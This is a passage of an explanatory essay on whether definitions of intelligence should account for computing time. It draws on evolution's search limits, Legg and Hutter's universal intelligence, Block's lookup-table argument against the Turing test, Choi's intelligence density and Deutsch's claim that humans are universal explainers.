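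Another of his results covers every possible form of evolution, including those with sex, large mutations or mechanisms nobody has discovered yet. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, none of them can find local peaks in polynomial time on all landscapes of this kind. All these results concern worst cases, however, and Kaznatcheev couldn't say how often such cases occur in nature. The largest complete landscape measured at the time covered just six positions in the genome.

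### Which functions can evolve

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) uses learning theory to ask which responses to the environment a population can evolve with a realistic number of organisms and generations. In his model, an organism faces *n* conditions, each present or absent, such as whether a cell is making a certain protein. An ideal response makes the best choice, to respond or not, for every combination of conditions. A class of ideal responses is evolvable if a population can get close to any member of the class from any starting point, using a number of variants and generations that is polynomial in *n*.

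Suppose the best rule is to respond when proteins 1 and 4 are both present, and all combinations of proteins are equally common. An organism that responds when proteins 2 and 3 are both present does the right thing in 5/8 of cases. A mutation that replaces 3 with 4 raises this to 6/8, and a second mutation that replaces 2 with 1 makes the response right every time. Valiant proved that rules of this form are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

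He also showed that a population needs exponentially many organisms or generations to evolve an arbitrary parity rule. Such a rule might require the organism to respond when an odd number of proteins from a certain group are present. With *n* proteins there are 2^*n* possible groups, and an organism that uses a wrong one will be right in exactly half of all cases, even if its group differs from the correct one by a single protein. This is like Dawkins's program with a checker that accepts only the whole phrase.

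A person who could look at the individual cases would find this problem easy. Each case gives one equation about which proteins are in the group, and slightly more than *n* random cases are usually enough to solve for all of them. Evolution can't do this because an organism's reproductive success reflects its combined performance over many cases. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes evolution as channeling everything about the environment through a "one-dimensional bottleneck". *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) makes the restriction precise. Within polynomial limits, the functions that can evolve are those a learner could find if told only how strongly various guesses correlate with the right answer.

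Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, programmed Valiant's model with up to 50 conditions and tested each variant on 1,000 cases per generation. Parity rules failed to evolve, as the theory predicts. Neutral mutations, which make no noticeable difference to performance, were essential for getting off flat stretches, where a population that accepted only improvements could get stuck.

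### Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski has been running a direct test of evolution's speed since 24 February 1988. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* reports that his experiment began with 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which had gone through more than 70,000 generations by 2019. Each day, the laboratory moves a sample of every population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, another potential food, but *E. coli* normally can't take it in when oxygen is present.

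After about 31,500 generations, one of the 12 E. coli populations evolved the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen. None of the other 11 had done so by the time Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski published the result in 2008. They also restarted the experiment from frozen samples of the successful population. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that earlier mutations had made the final step possible.

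Each population produces roughly 500 million new cells a day, so the successful one had produced about two trillion by then. That many blind trials would cover every DNA sequence of just 20 bases. Blount and his colleagues later found that the decisive mutation had duplicated about 3,000 bases, putting a copy of a gene for transporting citrate next to a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present. The bacteria already had both parts, much as in the regeneration process.

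The number of generations also depends on the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported obtaining 46 citrate-using mutants of *E. coli* by growing the bacteria with citrate and little or no other food. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations. Lenski's 31,500 generations are therefore not a fixed measure of how hard this ability is to evolve.

The bacteria in Lenski's experiment were still getting fitter after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, as one would expect if peaks are hard to reach. But Kaznatcheev pointed out that they could also have been moving from one easily reached peak to another.

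### Does evolution learn?

The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry give evolution more credit. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), they argue that the similarity between evolution and learning is more than a metaphor. Mutations in DNA may be random, but their effects on the body aren't, because they act through networks of genes that control how the body develops. These networks also evolve, so past selection can change which variations are likely to appear in the future.

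An animal's left and right legs usually need to be the same length. If its gene network has evolved so that one mutation lengthens both, adapting to an environment that later favours longer legs takes only one mutation instead of two matching ones. Watson and Szathmáry compare this to a neural network that learns which features tend to occur together by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.

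Watson and Szathmáry argue that evolution, like a learner, can do well on future examples it hasn't seen if they share regularities with past ones. This is their reply to the objection that natural selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a gene network because it will be useful later.

If they are right, evolution is even less like blind enumeration than Dawkins's program suggests. But a process that learns can still be slow or limited. Valiant also treats evolution as a form of learning, and his result about parity applies no matter how organisms represent the rule or how their gene networks shape the variation.

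One can also defend evolution by pointing out that the engineers it is compared with start with brains that evolution built. A fair comparison might count some of the 10^44 experiments as part of the engineers' work. How many depends on how much of human problem-solving is inherited. Some theories of the mind explain quick thinking by assuming that evolution has supplied the necessary shortcuts. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that three such theories only shift the hard computation from the individual to evolution. No process with polynomial resources could reliably find the shortcuts these theories need, so people may inherit less of their problem-solving than the theories assume.

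### What unlimited time would change

Unlimited time would remove many of these obstacles. Exponentially long climbs eventually end, and a population that drifts for long enough will find the right parity rule by chance. Local peaks are harder to leave because any one mutation from a peak makes the organism less fit, so a population may have to wait for several mutations to occur together. If each base changes once in a billion births, and each of the other three letters is equally likely to replace it, a particular combination of four changes in one birth takes about 10^38 births on average. Five changes take more than 10^47, over a thousand times Yudkowsky's estimate for all births in history.

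A population can also leave a peak if the environment changes or if a slightly harmful mutation spreads by chance in a small population. But selection can make escape less likely. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* found that on rugged landscapes, which have many peaks, the mutation rate usually evolves to a low value, even though a higher one would lead to better adaptation in the long run. Most mutations are harmful when they occur, and the benefits of crossing a valley come too late for selection to favor a higher rate.

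A population can also get stuck below a peak. The genetic code, which translates DNA into proteins, limits the damage from copying errors, but not as well as it could. *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm* quotes a finding by Novozhilov and colleagues that the standard code is only about halfway up its local peak. A common explanation is that almost any change to the code would now alter many proteins at once and kill the organism.

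If any genome can mutate into any other with some tiny probability, a population that never dies out will eventually produce every possible genome up to a given length. But real populations do die out. If a population has at least a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in each generation, its chance of surviving *t* generations is at most (1 − 10^−6)^*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows. Given unlimited time, it will almost certainly die out, perhaps before it finds the answer. Blind enumeration only works if the search can continue after every failed attempt, which extinction prevents.

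A definition without time limits therefore doesn't have to rank evolution with the best minds. Evolution would tie with the enumerator only if the population were immortal, its genomes could grow to any length, and every problem affected reproduction. Yudkowsky's objection applies to that imaginary population. Human engineers with unlimited time could tie with the enumerator much more easily, by writing the program themselves and leaving it running.

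## Why do Legg and Hutter leave computing time out?

Universal intelligence does not depend on how much computing an agent does between actions. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately. They had collected several definitions that stress efficiency, including those of Kurzweil and of Newell and Simon. The computer scientist David Poole and his co-authors described an intelligent agent as one that makes appropriate choices "given perceptual limitations and finite computation". The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter thought that adding resource limits to a definition was "either superfluous, or wrong".

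### Superfluous or wrong

If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, as they seem to be, they constrain every agent whether or not a definition of intelligence mentions them. Legg and Hutter suggested that the definitions of Poole, Newell and Simon, and Kurzweil, which include such limits, might be superfluous in that respect. But if computing isn't fundamentally limited, a definition that assumes limits gives the wrong answer. Someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to say that machines built with it weren't intelligent.

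The example of the new computer is a good objection to Wang's definition. Taken literally, that definition requires an agent's resources to be insufficient, so a machine could lose its intelligence by getting a better processor. The example hardly counts against a definition that sets a time limit, because if intelligence means solving hard problems within an hour, the new computer would solve more of them than any earlier machine and rank higher.

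Legg and Hutter made a similar objection to a test that W. D. Smith had proposed in an unpublished report. Smith wanted to score agents on problems from the class P, the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether a two-table seating exists is one such problem. The three-table version belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and most experts believe that it lies outside P. Legg and Hutter argued that agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them solve some of these harder problems, but Smith's test would leave those problems out. This is a fair criticism of limiting which problems count, but it doesn't apply to limiting the agent's time, because the hard problems stay in the test and any agent that solves them in time gets the credit.

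### Does the environment keep time?

A definition of intelligence doesn't need resource limits if slow agents already earn less reward. Similarly, rules for comparing high jumpers don't need to mention gravity, because it already affects every jump. In real life, slowness often does reduce reward. For example, a driver who takes a minute to decide whether to brake will crash, however good the decision.

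In the universal intelligence framework, though, the agent and the environment take turns, and nothing happens until the agent acts, so an environment can set a deadline of ten cycles but not one of ten seconds. Legg and Hutter say that taking turns is "not a serious restriction". That is true for chess without clocks, but in a driving environment the car ahead would stay where it was while the driver thought.

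Legg and Hutter do care about speed when it is measured in cycles. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has earned about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 cycles, the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards are worth compared with late ones, and in the final formula the rewards each environment gives determine that weighting.

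Legg and Hutter also considered whether an agent must solve a problem immediately, after some learning, or only eventually. They wrote that eventual success "might not require much intelligence at all", since trying a vast number of solutions might be enough, which is the standard objection to blind enumeration. But their formula penalizes only attempts made in the environment, so an agent can test solutions internally before acting without lowering its score.

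One could add a clock to the framework by making each cycle last one second. An agent still computing at the end of the second would automatically send the action "wait". Its delays would then be part of its behaviour, and the formula would count them.

Suppose there are 80 guests, and a correct seating in cycle *k* earns 2^(−*k*). The host, using her better method on a laptop, answers in the first cycle and earns 1/2. An internal enumerator that checks 10^18 seatings a second may have to go through about 6 × 10^23 seatings, which is half the list, since the other half contains the same seatings with the tables swapped. That takes a week, or about 600,000 cycles, so its reward could be as low as 2^(−600,000).

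With such a clock, Legg and Hutter would be right that the definition doesn't need to mention computing time separately. But someone would have to choose the length of a cycle, which would act as a time limit. If each cycle lasted a month, the host and the enumerator would tie again at 1/2. The score would also depend on the hardware, since the same program sends fewer "wait" actions on a faster machine. The actual formula avoids both problems by ignoring the time between actions.

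Legg and Hutter do consider running time when they discuss how to turn the definition into a practical test. They suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts how long a program runs, because people wouldn't usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to finish. But this program describes the environment, so the change would affect how much weight each environment gets without limiting the agent's computing time.

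### The rat with human abilities

Legg and Hutter also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400. If intelligence were ability divided by brain weight, this rat would be 700 times as intelligent as a person, and a rat with one per cent of human ability would still be seven times as intelligent.

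The example is convincing about brain size, but it doesn't show that time is irrelevant. A rat with human abilities presumably also answers questions about as quickly as a human does. Rats live for two or three years, so a rat that gave the same answers but needed a year for each would answer only two or three questions in its life. It is much less obvious that this rat would be as intelligent as a person.

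Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the "efficiency of intelligence", which is the amount of intelligence an agent achieves per unit of computing resources. They call finding the most efficient algorithms a key goal of artificial intelligence. On this view, the original rat is as intelligent as a human and more efficient, and the host is as good at the seating game as the internal enumerator and far more efficient. This position is consistent, and it means that part of the dispute is over which quantity should be called "intelligence".

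But ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour Legg and Hutter. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives an example about knowledge. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" picks out exactly one number, and a program could find it within a known maximum number of steps, but that number doesn't seem to count as a known prime.

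Aaronson suggests that we know the record prime but not the next one because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first, while nobody knows a similarly fast method guaranteed to find the second. He makes the same point about questions such as "Do you know Spanish?", which seem to be about whether a person can answer in a reasonable time. If he is right, the everyday word "know" already includes a rough time limit. "Intelligence" may not work the same way, but the example weakens the claim that we normally judge minds without regard to the resources they use.

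### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that performance alone isn't enough for intelligence. He criticized the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine or a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell the difference. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line.

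This machine is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made answer. John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. Block's machine would pass the test, but he thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers supplied all the intelligence in its answers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often describe his machine as a decisive objection to the claim that passing the test is logically sufficient for intelligence.

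Legg and Hutter accept that universal intelligence is open to the same challenge. Their formula ranks some lookup tables near the top. The weighted rewards from all environments add up to at most 1, so the part that comes after cycle *T* can be made as small as one likes by choosing a large enough *T*. In *T* cycles, an agent can encounter only finitely many histories. A finite table could list the action that AIXI, the top-ranked agent, would take after each of them, and it would score almost as high as AIXI. Nobody could write this table, because no program can compute all of AIXI's choices, but the definition doesn't penalize it.

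Legg and Hutter reply to Block, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". A high score means that an agent can solve a huge range of problems, whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of answers. They wanted a definition that would help people build powerful machines, so they cared about an agent's internal workings only if these affected its performance. Block thought that intelligence depended partly on the internal workings themselves. They disagree about what "intelligence" should mean, and observing a machine's behaviour for longer wouldn't resolve that.

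### How large would the table be?

A conversation of 1,000 characters is very short, at fewer than 200 words. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1,000 possible texts of that length, or about 10^1,431. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need about 10^1,351 universes.

Most of these texts are gibberish, and Block's programmers would store only conversations in which the machine's lines made sense. Legg and Hutter report that humans can predict English text well enough to compress it to about 1 bit per character, which suggests there are roughly 2^1,000, or 10^301, plausible texts of 1,000 characters. That is still about 10^221 for every atom. At one text per atom, the universe could store all the plausible texts of about 265 characters. If the table must also cover any nonsense the judge might type,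 the limit falls to about 55 characters.

Block's argument only requires his machine to be logically possible, so the machine's size doesn't refute him. Legg and Hutter don't use its size against him, and they couldn't, because their own argument relies on a computer that may be physically impossible. But the size does affect what one can infer when a real machine passes the test.

### Passing the test as evidence

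Aaronson used the lookup table to argue against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had claimed that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Suppose, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length and what a particular person would say next in each. The table would be enormous, but a computer could in principle follow it. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass the test must therefore address the resources it would need.

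One could still speculate that every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, in which case no program would be much better than the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this. Even if it were true, he thinks there would be little hope of proving it now, since nobody can even prove that P and NP are different.

He also discusses how others have used the same point against John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined someone who doesn't know Chinese answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and argued that following such rules isn't understanding. Critics replied that the story makes people picture something as crude as a lookup table. They argued that a compact program that answered efficiently would have to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, since otherwise nobody could explain how it managed with so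 few resources.

If the critics are right, two machines could give exactly the same answers while only the efficient one had a mind, because it was efficient. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position". His argument against Penrose doesn't depend on the idea, because it is only about whether a computer could pass the test.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile two common attitudes. Many philosophers think passing the Turing test can't be sufficient for intelligence, because Block's machine could pass it. Yet if a real machine passed a full test, refusing to call it intelligent would seem stubborn. In an earlier summary of the argument, Shieber (2006) proposed that the test should count as statistical rather than logical proof, given weak assumptions about what could actually exist.

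The title refers to a method from computer science in which a checker questions someone until the chance of being fooled is negligible. For example, a table with one entry per atom in the universe would cover only about one in 10^221 of the plausible conversations of 1,000 characters. If the judge picked a conversation at random, the table would almost certainly have no answer ready, so a machine that passed would almost certainly not be a table.

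Real judges don't choose at random, and a table of common questions would do much better than this calculation suggests, so the judge needs to ask unusual questions that depend on what came before. Even then, passing is only evidence, and further facts can outweigh it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the philosopher James Moor's similar view that the test is inductive. On his reading, a judge doesn't have to conclude that Block's machine is intelligent.

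The statistical argument also depends on the physical limits that Legg and Hutter would leave out of the definition. If someone discovered a computer with unlimited storage, a lookup table could pass any test of a fixed length, and passing would no longer show much about how the machine worked. Recognizing an intelligent process from its behavior may therefore require resource limits, even if the definition doesn't mention them.

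### Fast and enormous, or tiny and slow

Ruling out lookup tables doesn't rule out blind enumeration, which has the opposite weakness. In the seating puzzle with 200 guests, there are 19,900 pairs of guests. Each pair either has or hasn't quarrelled, so there are 2^19,900 possible lists of quarrels, or about 10^5,990. A lookup table needs an entry for each list, but it can find the right entry by going through the pairs once and following a different branch depending on whether each pair has quarrelled.

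| Method | What it has to store | Work for 200 guests |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | about 10^5,990 answers | about 20,000 steps |
| Blind enumeration | a short program | up to 1.6 × 10^60 checks |
| The host's method | a short program | fewer than 8 million steps |

Of the three methods, only the host's would meet both a limit of one gigabyte of storage and a limit of one billion steps. The lookup table would exceed only the storage limit, since it takes even fewer steps than the host's method, and the enumerator would exceed only the step limit.

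A limit in seconds would exclude large tables too, because signals can't travel faster than light. A machine that has to answer within one second can only use memory within 150,000 kilometres, since the signal has to get there and back. Solid matter has roughly 10^29 atoms per cubic metre, so a sphere of that radius could hold about 10^54 entries at one per atom, enough for every possible text of up to 37 characters. The table's 20,000 steps seem fast only because a step count ignores how far away the memory is.

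A time limit that starts when the question is asked also doesn't count the work of preparing the answers. Someone has to solve all 10^5,990 puzzles before the table is ready. Even a compact program can be hard to find. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find.

### Memorizing and knowing

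Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a definition that would exclude lookup tables by their size. It divides the number of bits needed to count a system's independent outputs by the length of its description, also in bits. Two outputs are independent if one doesn't help to give a shorter description of the other. Choi calls the result intelligence density:

*I*(*S*) = log₂ *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

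Here, *N*(*S*) is the number of independent outputs the system *S* can produce in response to different inputs, and *C*(*S*) is the length of its program and stored data.

For example, a multiplication table for single digits has 81 entries of about 7 bits each, so it takes 567 bits to describe. Since log₂ 81 is about 6.3, its density is about 0.011. Adding roughly 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying gives a program that can multiply numbers of any length. The program's density is about 1 for 100-digit numbers and keeps rising as the numbers get longer, because the program stays the same length.

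Choi says that a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit in this way. A system merely memorizes if its description must grow with the number of its answers. Block's machine memorizes, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, it would need more than 10^400 bits.

Choi also argues that a finite rulebook for all of Chinese can't be a lookup table, since one can ask infinitely many arithmetic questions in Chinese. But Block's machine only has to handle conversations of limited length, and Aaronson points out that human conversational capacity is finite. For such a test, Choi has to rely largely on the amount of storage the table would need.

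The formula has no term for time. Choi acknowledges that people consider speed when they judge intelligence, and says that the measure captures this "indirectly", through a trade-off between speed and length. The shortest program has the highest density but may be slow. Storing shortcuts and intermediate results may make a program faster, but it also makes the description longer, which can lower the program's score.

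Suppose the enumerator for the seating puzzle takes 1,000 bits to describe and the host's method takes 2,000. With 200 guests, each can produce about 2^200 different seatings, so the enumerator has an intelligence density of 0.2 and the host's method 0.1. Both densities grow without limit as the number of guests increases. This definition therefore counts both programs as knowing how to seat guests, and it gives the slower enumerator twice the density of the host's method.

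Choi writes that a system would refute the definition if its density grew without limit but no one would call it intelligent. Choi knows of no such system, but blind enumeration is a good candidate. It solves seating puzzles of any size but learns nothing from a failed attempt. Choi could reply that the enumerator does know how to seat 200 guests, even though it might need more than 10^34 years.

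## If we could understand anything given enough time, could another mind be more intelligent?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, argues that humans can understand anything that any other being can. If he is right, no alien or machine will ever have an idea that is permanently beyond us. That would rule out a fundamentally more intelligent mind only if we measure intelligence by what a mind would understand eventually, which is the kind of standard that ranked blind enumeration first.

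### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch made the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if "capacity" means speed and memory, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper. Brains and computers are already universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

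Deutsch thought that if Rees meant a limit on human understanding that no extra speed or memory could remove, the suggestion amounted to saying that the world cannot be explained. He compared a realm that only superhuman minds could explain to the realms of the old gods. He concluded that humans can explain everything that has an explanation.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". For him, an explanation is an account of what is there, what it does, and how and why. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people create explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. Deutsch tentatively assumes that this ability has no intermediate levels, so any being that has it can explain as much as any other that does. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as people do. He argued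 that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalize.

### Egan's threshold

The science fiction writer Greg Egan makes a similar but more cautious claim. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), an extract posted by his interviewer, the philosopher Russell Blackford, Egan says humans have crossed a threshold that puts them, in a certain sense, on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

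Egan compares his 1988 Amiga 500 with his 2008 iMac. The old computer could do anything the new one could, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so he would need about 280,000 of them to match a 250-gigabyte hard disk, an ordinary size for an iMac that year. Egan suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, but we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

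In the same interview, Egan says that advanced science mostly involves fairly simple manipulations of unfamiliar ideas, and that many card games have more complex rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics behind general relativity. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn physics, but it is weaker evidence about aliens. Humans produced all the science we know, so it isn't surprising that humans can follow it.

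His exception for real-time tasks also covers a lot of what people use intelligence for, such as deciding whether to brake while driving, where taking a minute is too slow.

### What universality guarantees

A universal machine can imitate any other computing machine by reading a description of that machine's rules and input, then working out each step it would take. This requires only a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one, and choosing the next instruction based on what it has read. Computer scientists call a system that can do this Turing-complete. Deutsch extends the idea to physics in a 2012 essay (published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School, 2012). He argues that with enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer could emulate anything that physical objects do, which would include the workings of an alien's brain, in as much detail as one likes.

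A universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no brain or computer has. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appeals to the limits of weaker machines in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). For example, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can't check whether the brackets match in every expression. If it has 100 states, it can track at most 100 depths of nesting, so it will fail on some more deeply nested expression. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence, a mind far superior to any human's, would for practical purposes be just as far beyond human comprehension.

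But someone who loses track of the brackets can write them down, and get more paper when the page is full. Yampolskiy accepts that a superintelligence would not have infinite memory or speed, and says only that it would appear to "unaugmented humans" as if it did. Since Deutsch is talking about humans with every tool they could acquire, both may be right.

A notebook may still not be enough for understanding. A commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* objected that grasping a complex relationship requires holding many parts of it in mind at once. Someone who worked through an alien's thoughts on paper by following rules could get every symbol right and, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, have no idea what the alien was thinking about.

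### Running a program and finding one

Universality guarantees that a machine can run any program it is given, with enough time and memory. Deutsch's conclusion also requires that a mind can find the right program or explanation by itself, which universality doesn't guarantee. A new Amiga with no disk in it was Turing-complete, but it couldn't play chess. Another commenter on Egan's interview pointed out that the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, yet Rybka is rated about 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players. With that gap, Rybka should win about 91 per cent of the points in a match.

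In a 2012 essay, Deutsch argued that universality makes AGI possible, because some program must be able to do what a brain does. But he also thought that sixty years of research had made no progress towards writing that program, and that nobody in 2012 could write it any better than Turing could have. The researchers had universal computers and, by Deutsch's account, universal brains, but they still lacked the program.

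Even getting a brain to run a given program is difficult. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch remarks that we have no hardware for uploading arbitrary information into our brains as programs. People have to learn, and Deutsch holds that they learn even what others tell them by guessing at the meaning and correcting their guesses. So even following someone else's explanation requires some ability to find things out.

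In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divided his argument into hardware and software parts. He considered whether some concepts might need a piece of brain that humans don't have. He answered that any such piece could only be a computer that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so people could add it to their brains. This is a good reply to the idea that aliens might have brain parts we could never use, but someone would still have to work out what the device should compute.

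Patel also asked about differences between people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except in cases like brain damage, although some would have to learn much of a different culture first. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never be motivated enough to learn it. The trouble with this answer is that whenever someone fails to understand a subject after years of trying, Deutsch can always say that they needed more motivation or background knowledge.

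Nobody has proved that people are universal explainers, whereas the existence of universal computers is a mathematical theorem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a version of the idea modelled on Turing's universal computation, in which some intelligences can understand any other in the same "explanatory complexity class". It leaves to future work what such a class would look like and how to prove that an intelligence is universal in this sense.

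Deutsch's comparison with the gods doesn't fill this gap. Some true explanation might be so hard to find that humans never come up with it, while another kind of mind does. That wouldn't require anything supernatural, just as an Amiga can lack a chess program without a supernatural cause.

### Direct and indirect reach

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach from its indirect reach. Direct reach is what the mind can do with the abilities it has. Indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building something else, such as a better mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes how he applied this distinction to three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best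 at jobs they can split up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, without necessarily being faster at the tasks humans can do.

These minds are good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. By this reasoning, humans also have that indirect reach if they could eventually build any of the three. Deutsch's argument is mostly about indirect reach, since he lets people add whatever tools they need.

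Two minds can have the same indirect reach even if one can't keep up with the other. A contributor to *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, an online discussion, remarked that one Einstein is already incomprehensible to most people, and asked what thousands of them would be like at a thousand times the speed. One thousand Einsteins at that speed would do about 2,700 years of thinking every day. A person might be able to understand any one of their results and still fall further behind each day.

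### Would a list of all explanations count?

A program that blindly prints every possible book would eventually print any explanation that fits in one, including those of the billion-year-old aliens. But it would need a checker to tell the good explanations from the false ones and the gibberish, so printing them may not count as eventually understanding them.

Deutsch would probably answer that no mechanical checker for explanations exists. He describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas "far too large to be searched exhaustively", but he thinks it differs from a chess program's search. The chess program has a fixed goal, and its designers improved it by limiting its search to moves likely to lead there. A person can decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. According to Deutsch, people create and revise their objectives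 as they search, and Popper was right that they have no criterion of truth for recognizing when they have succeeded.

This argument answers the case of a program that only prints strings, but it works less well against one that runs other programs. If, as Deutsch believes, all thinking is computation, then every possible thinker corresponds to some program, and that program includes whatever standards of criticism the thinker will invent. An enumerator could run all possible programs by dovetailing, giving each a few steps in turn, so every thinker would eventually get as far as it would have alone. These thinkers couldn't do experiments in the real world, but that wouldn't limit the ones doing mathematics.

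Deutsch could reply that the enumerator doesn't understand anything, though the thinkers inside it do. It treats cranks and physicists alike and has no way to identify which of them to believe. This seems right, and it distinguishes people from enumerators without mentioning time, because a person comes to prefer one explanation to its rivals. But it doesn't distinguish quick people from slow ones, since someone who needed a trillion years to reject each bad idea would still be a universal explainer.

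Deutsch also denies that evolution creates explanations. He told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest relies on vast knowledge in its genes. That lets it deal with trees it has never seen, but the wolf can't tell a story about the hunt. Natural selection produced the knowledge without any explanation of why it works.

So evolution can't reach explanations directly, however long it runs. It can reach them indirectly, because it produced people, who can create explanations. Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting in the universe. If we rank minds by their indirect reach, we should therefore credit natural selection with quantum theory.

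### A proof that takes 19,000 years

Suppose Nora finds a proof in a week. Omar would find it by the same steps, but he thinks a million times more slowly, so he would need about 19,000 years. With unlimited time, the two would prove the same theorems, but in 50 years of work Omar would get through only about a quarter of one per cent of this proof.

Others as slow as Omar could carry on from his notes, and about 380 careers of 50 years would add up to enough work. But each newcomer has to learn what the others have done. If learning a result takes a tenth as long as discovering it, the project stalls after 500 years of discoveries, because catching up then takes a whole career. To finish the proof, newcomers would have to learn more than 380 times as fast as their predecessors discovered. That may be possible, since students learn in a year mathematics that took centuries to develop, but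 universality doesn't guarantee it. A million Omars working at once could finish in a week if the proof split into a million independent parts, but they would be no faster than one Omar if every step depended on the one before.

Deutsch would give Omar better hardware. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. With a device that made him a million times faster, Omar would finish the proof in a week, just like Nora. But if inventing the device would take Nora a month, it would take Omar more than 80,000 years, over four times as long as the proof. He would therefore need someone faster to invent it for him before he could catch up.

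Deutsch thinks early humans could already create explanations, yet for hundreds of thousands of years they made so little progress that a typical person would not have noticed any in their lifetime. He attributes this to cultures that suppressed new ideas, not to slow brains. Whatever the cause, these people explained very little in all that time, even though they could explain anything.

Deutsch doesn't deny that such differences matter. He accepts that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. When Patel asked why AIs would be no more "fundamentally intelligent" than humans, Deutsch took this to mean that both are capable,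 in principle, of the same types of cognition. By that definition, Nora and Omar are equally intelligent, although in a lifetime Omar will finish less than 1 per cent of the work Nora does in a week.

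## Is it enough to be the fastest up to a constant factor?

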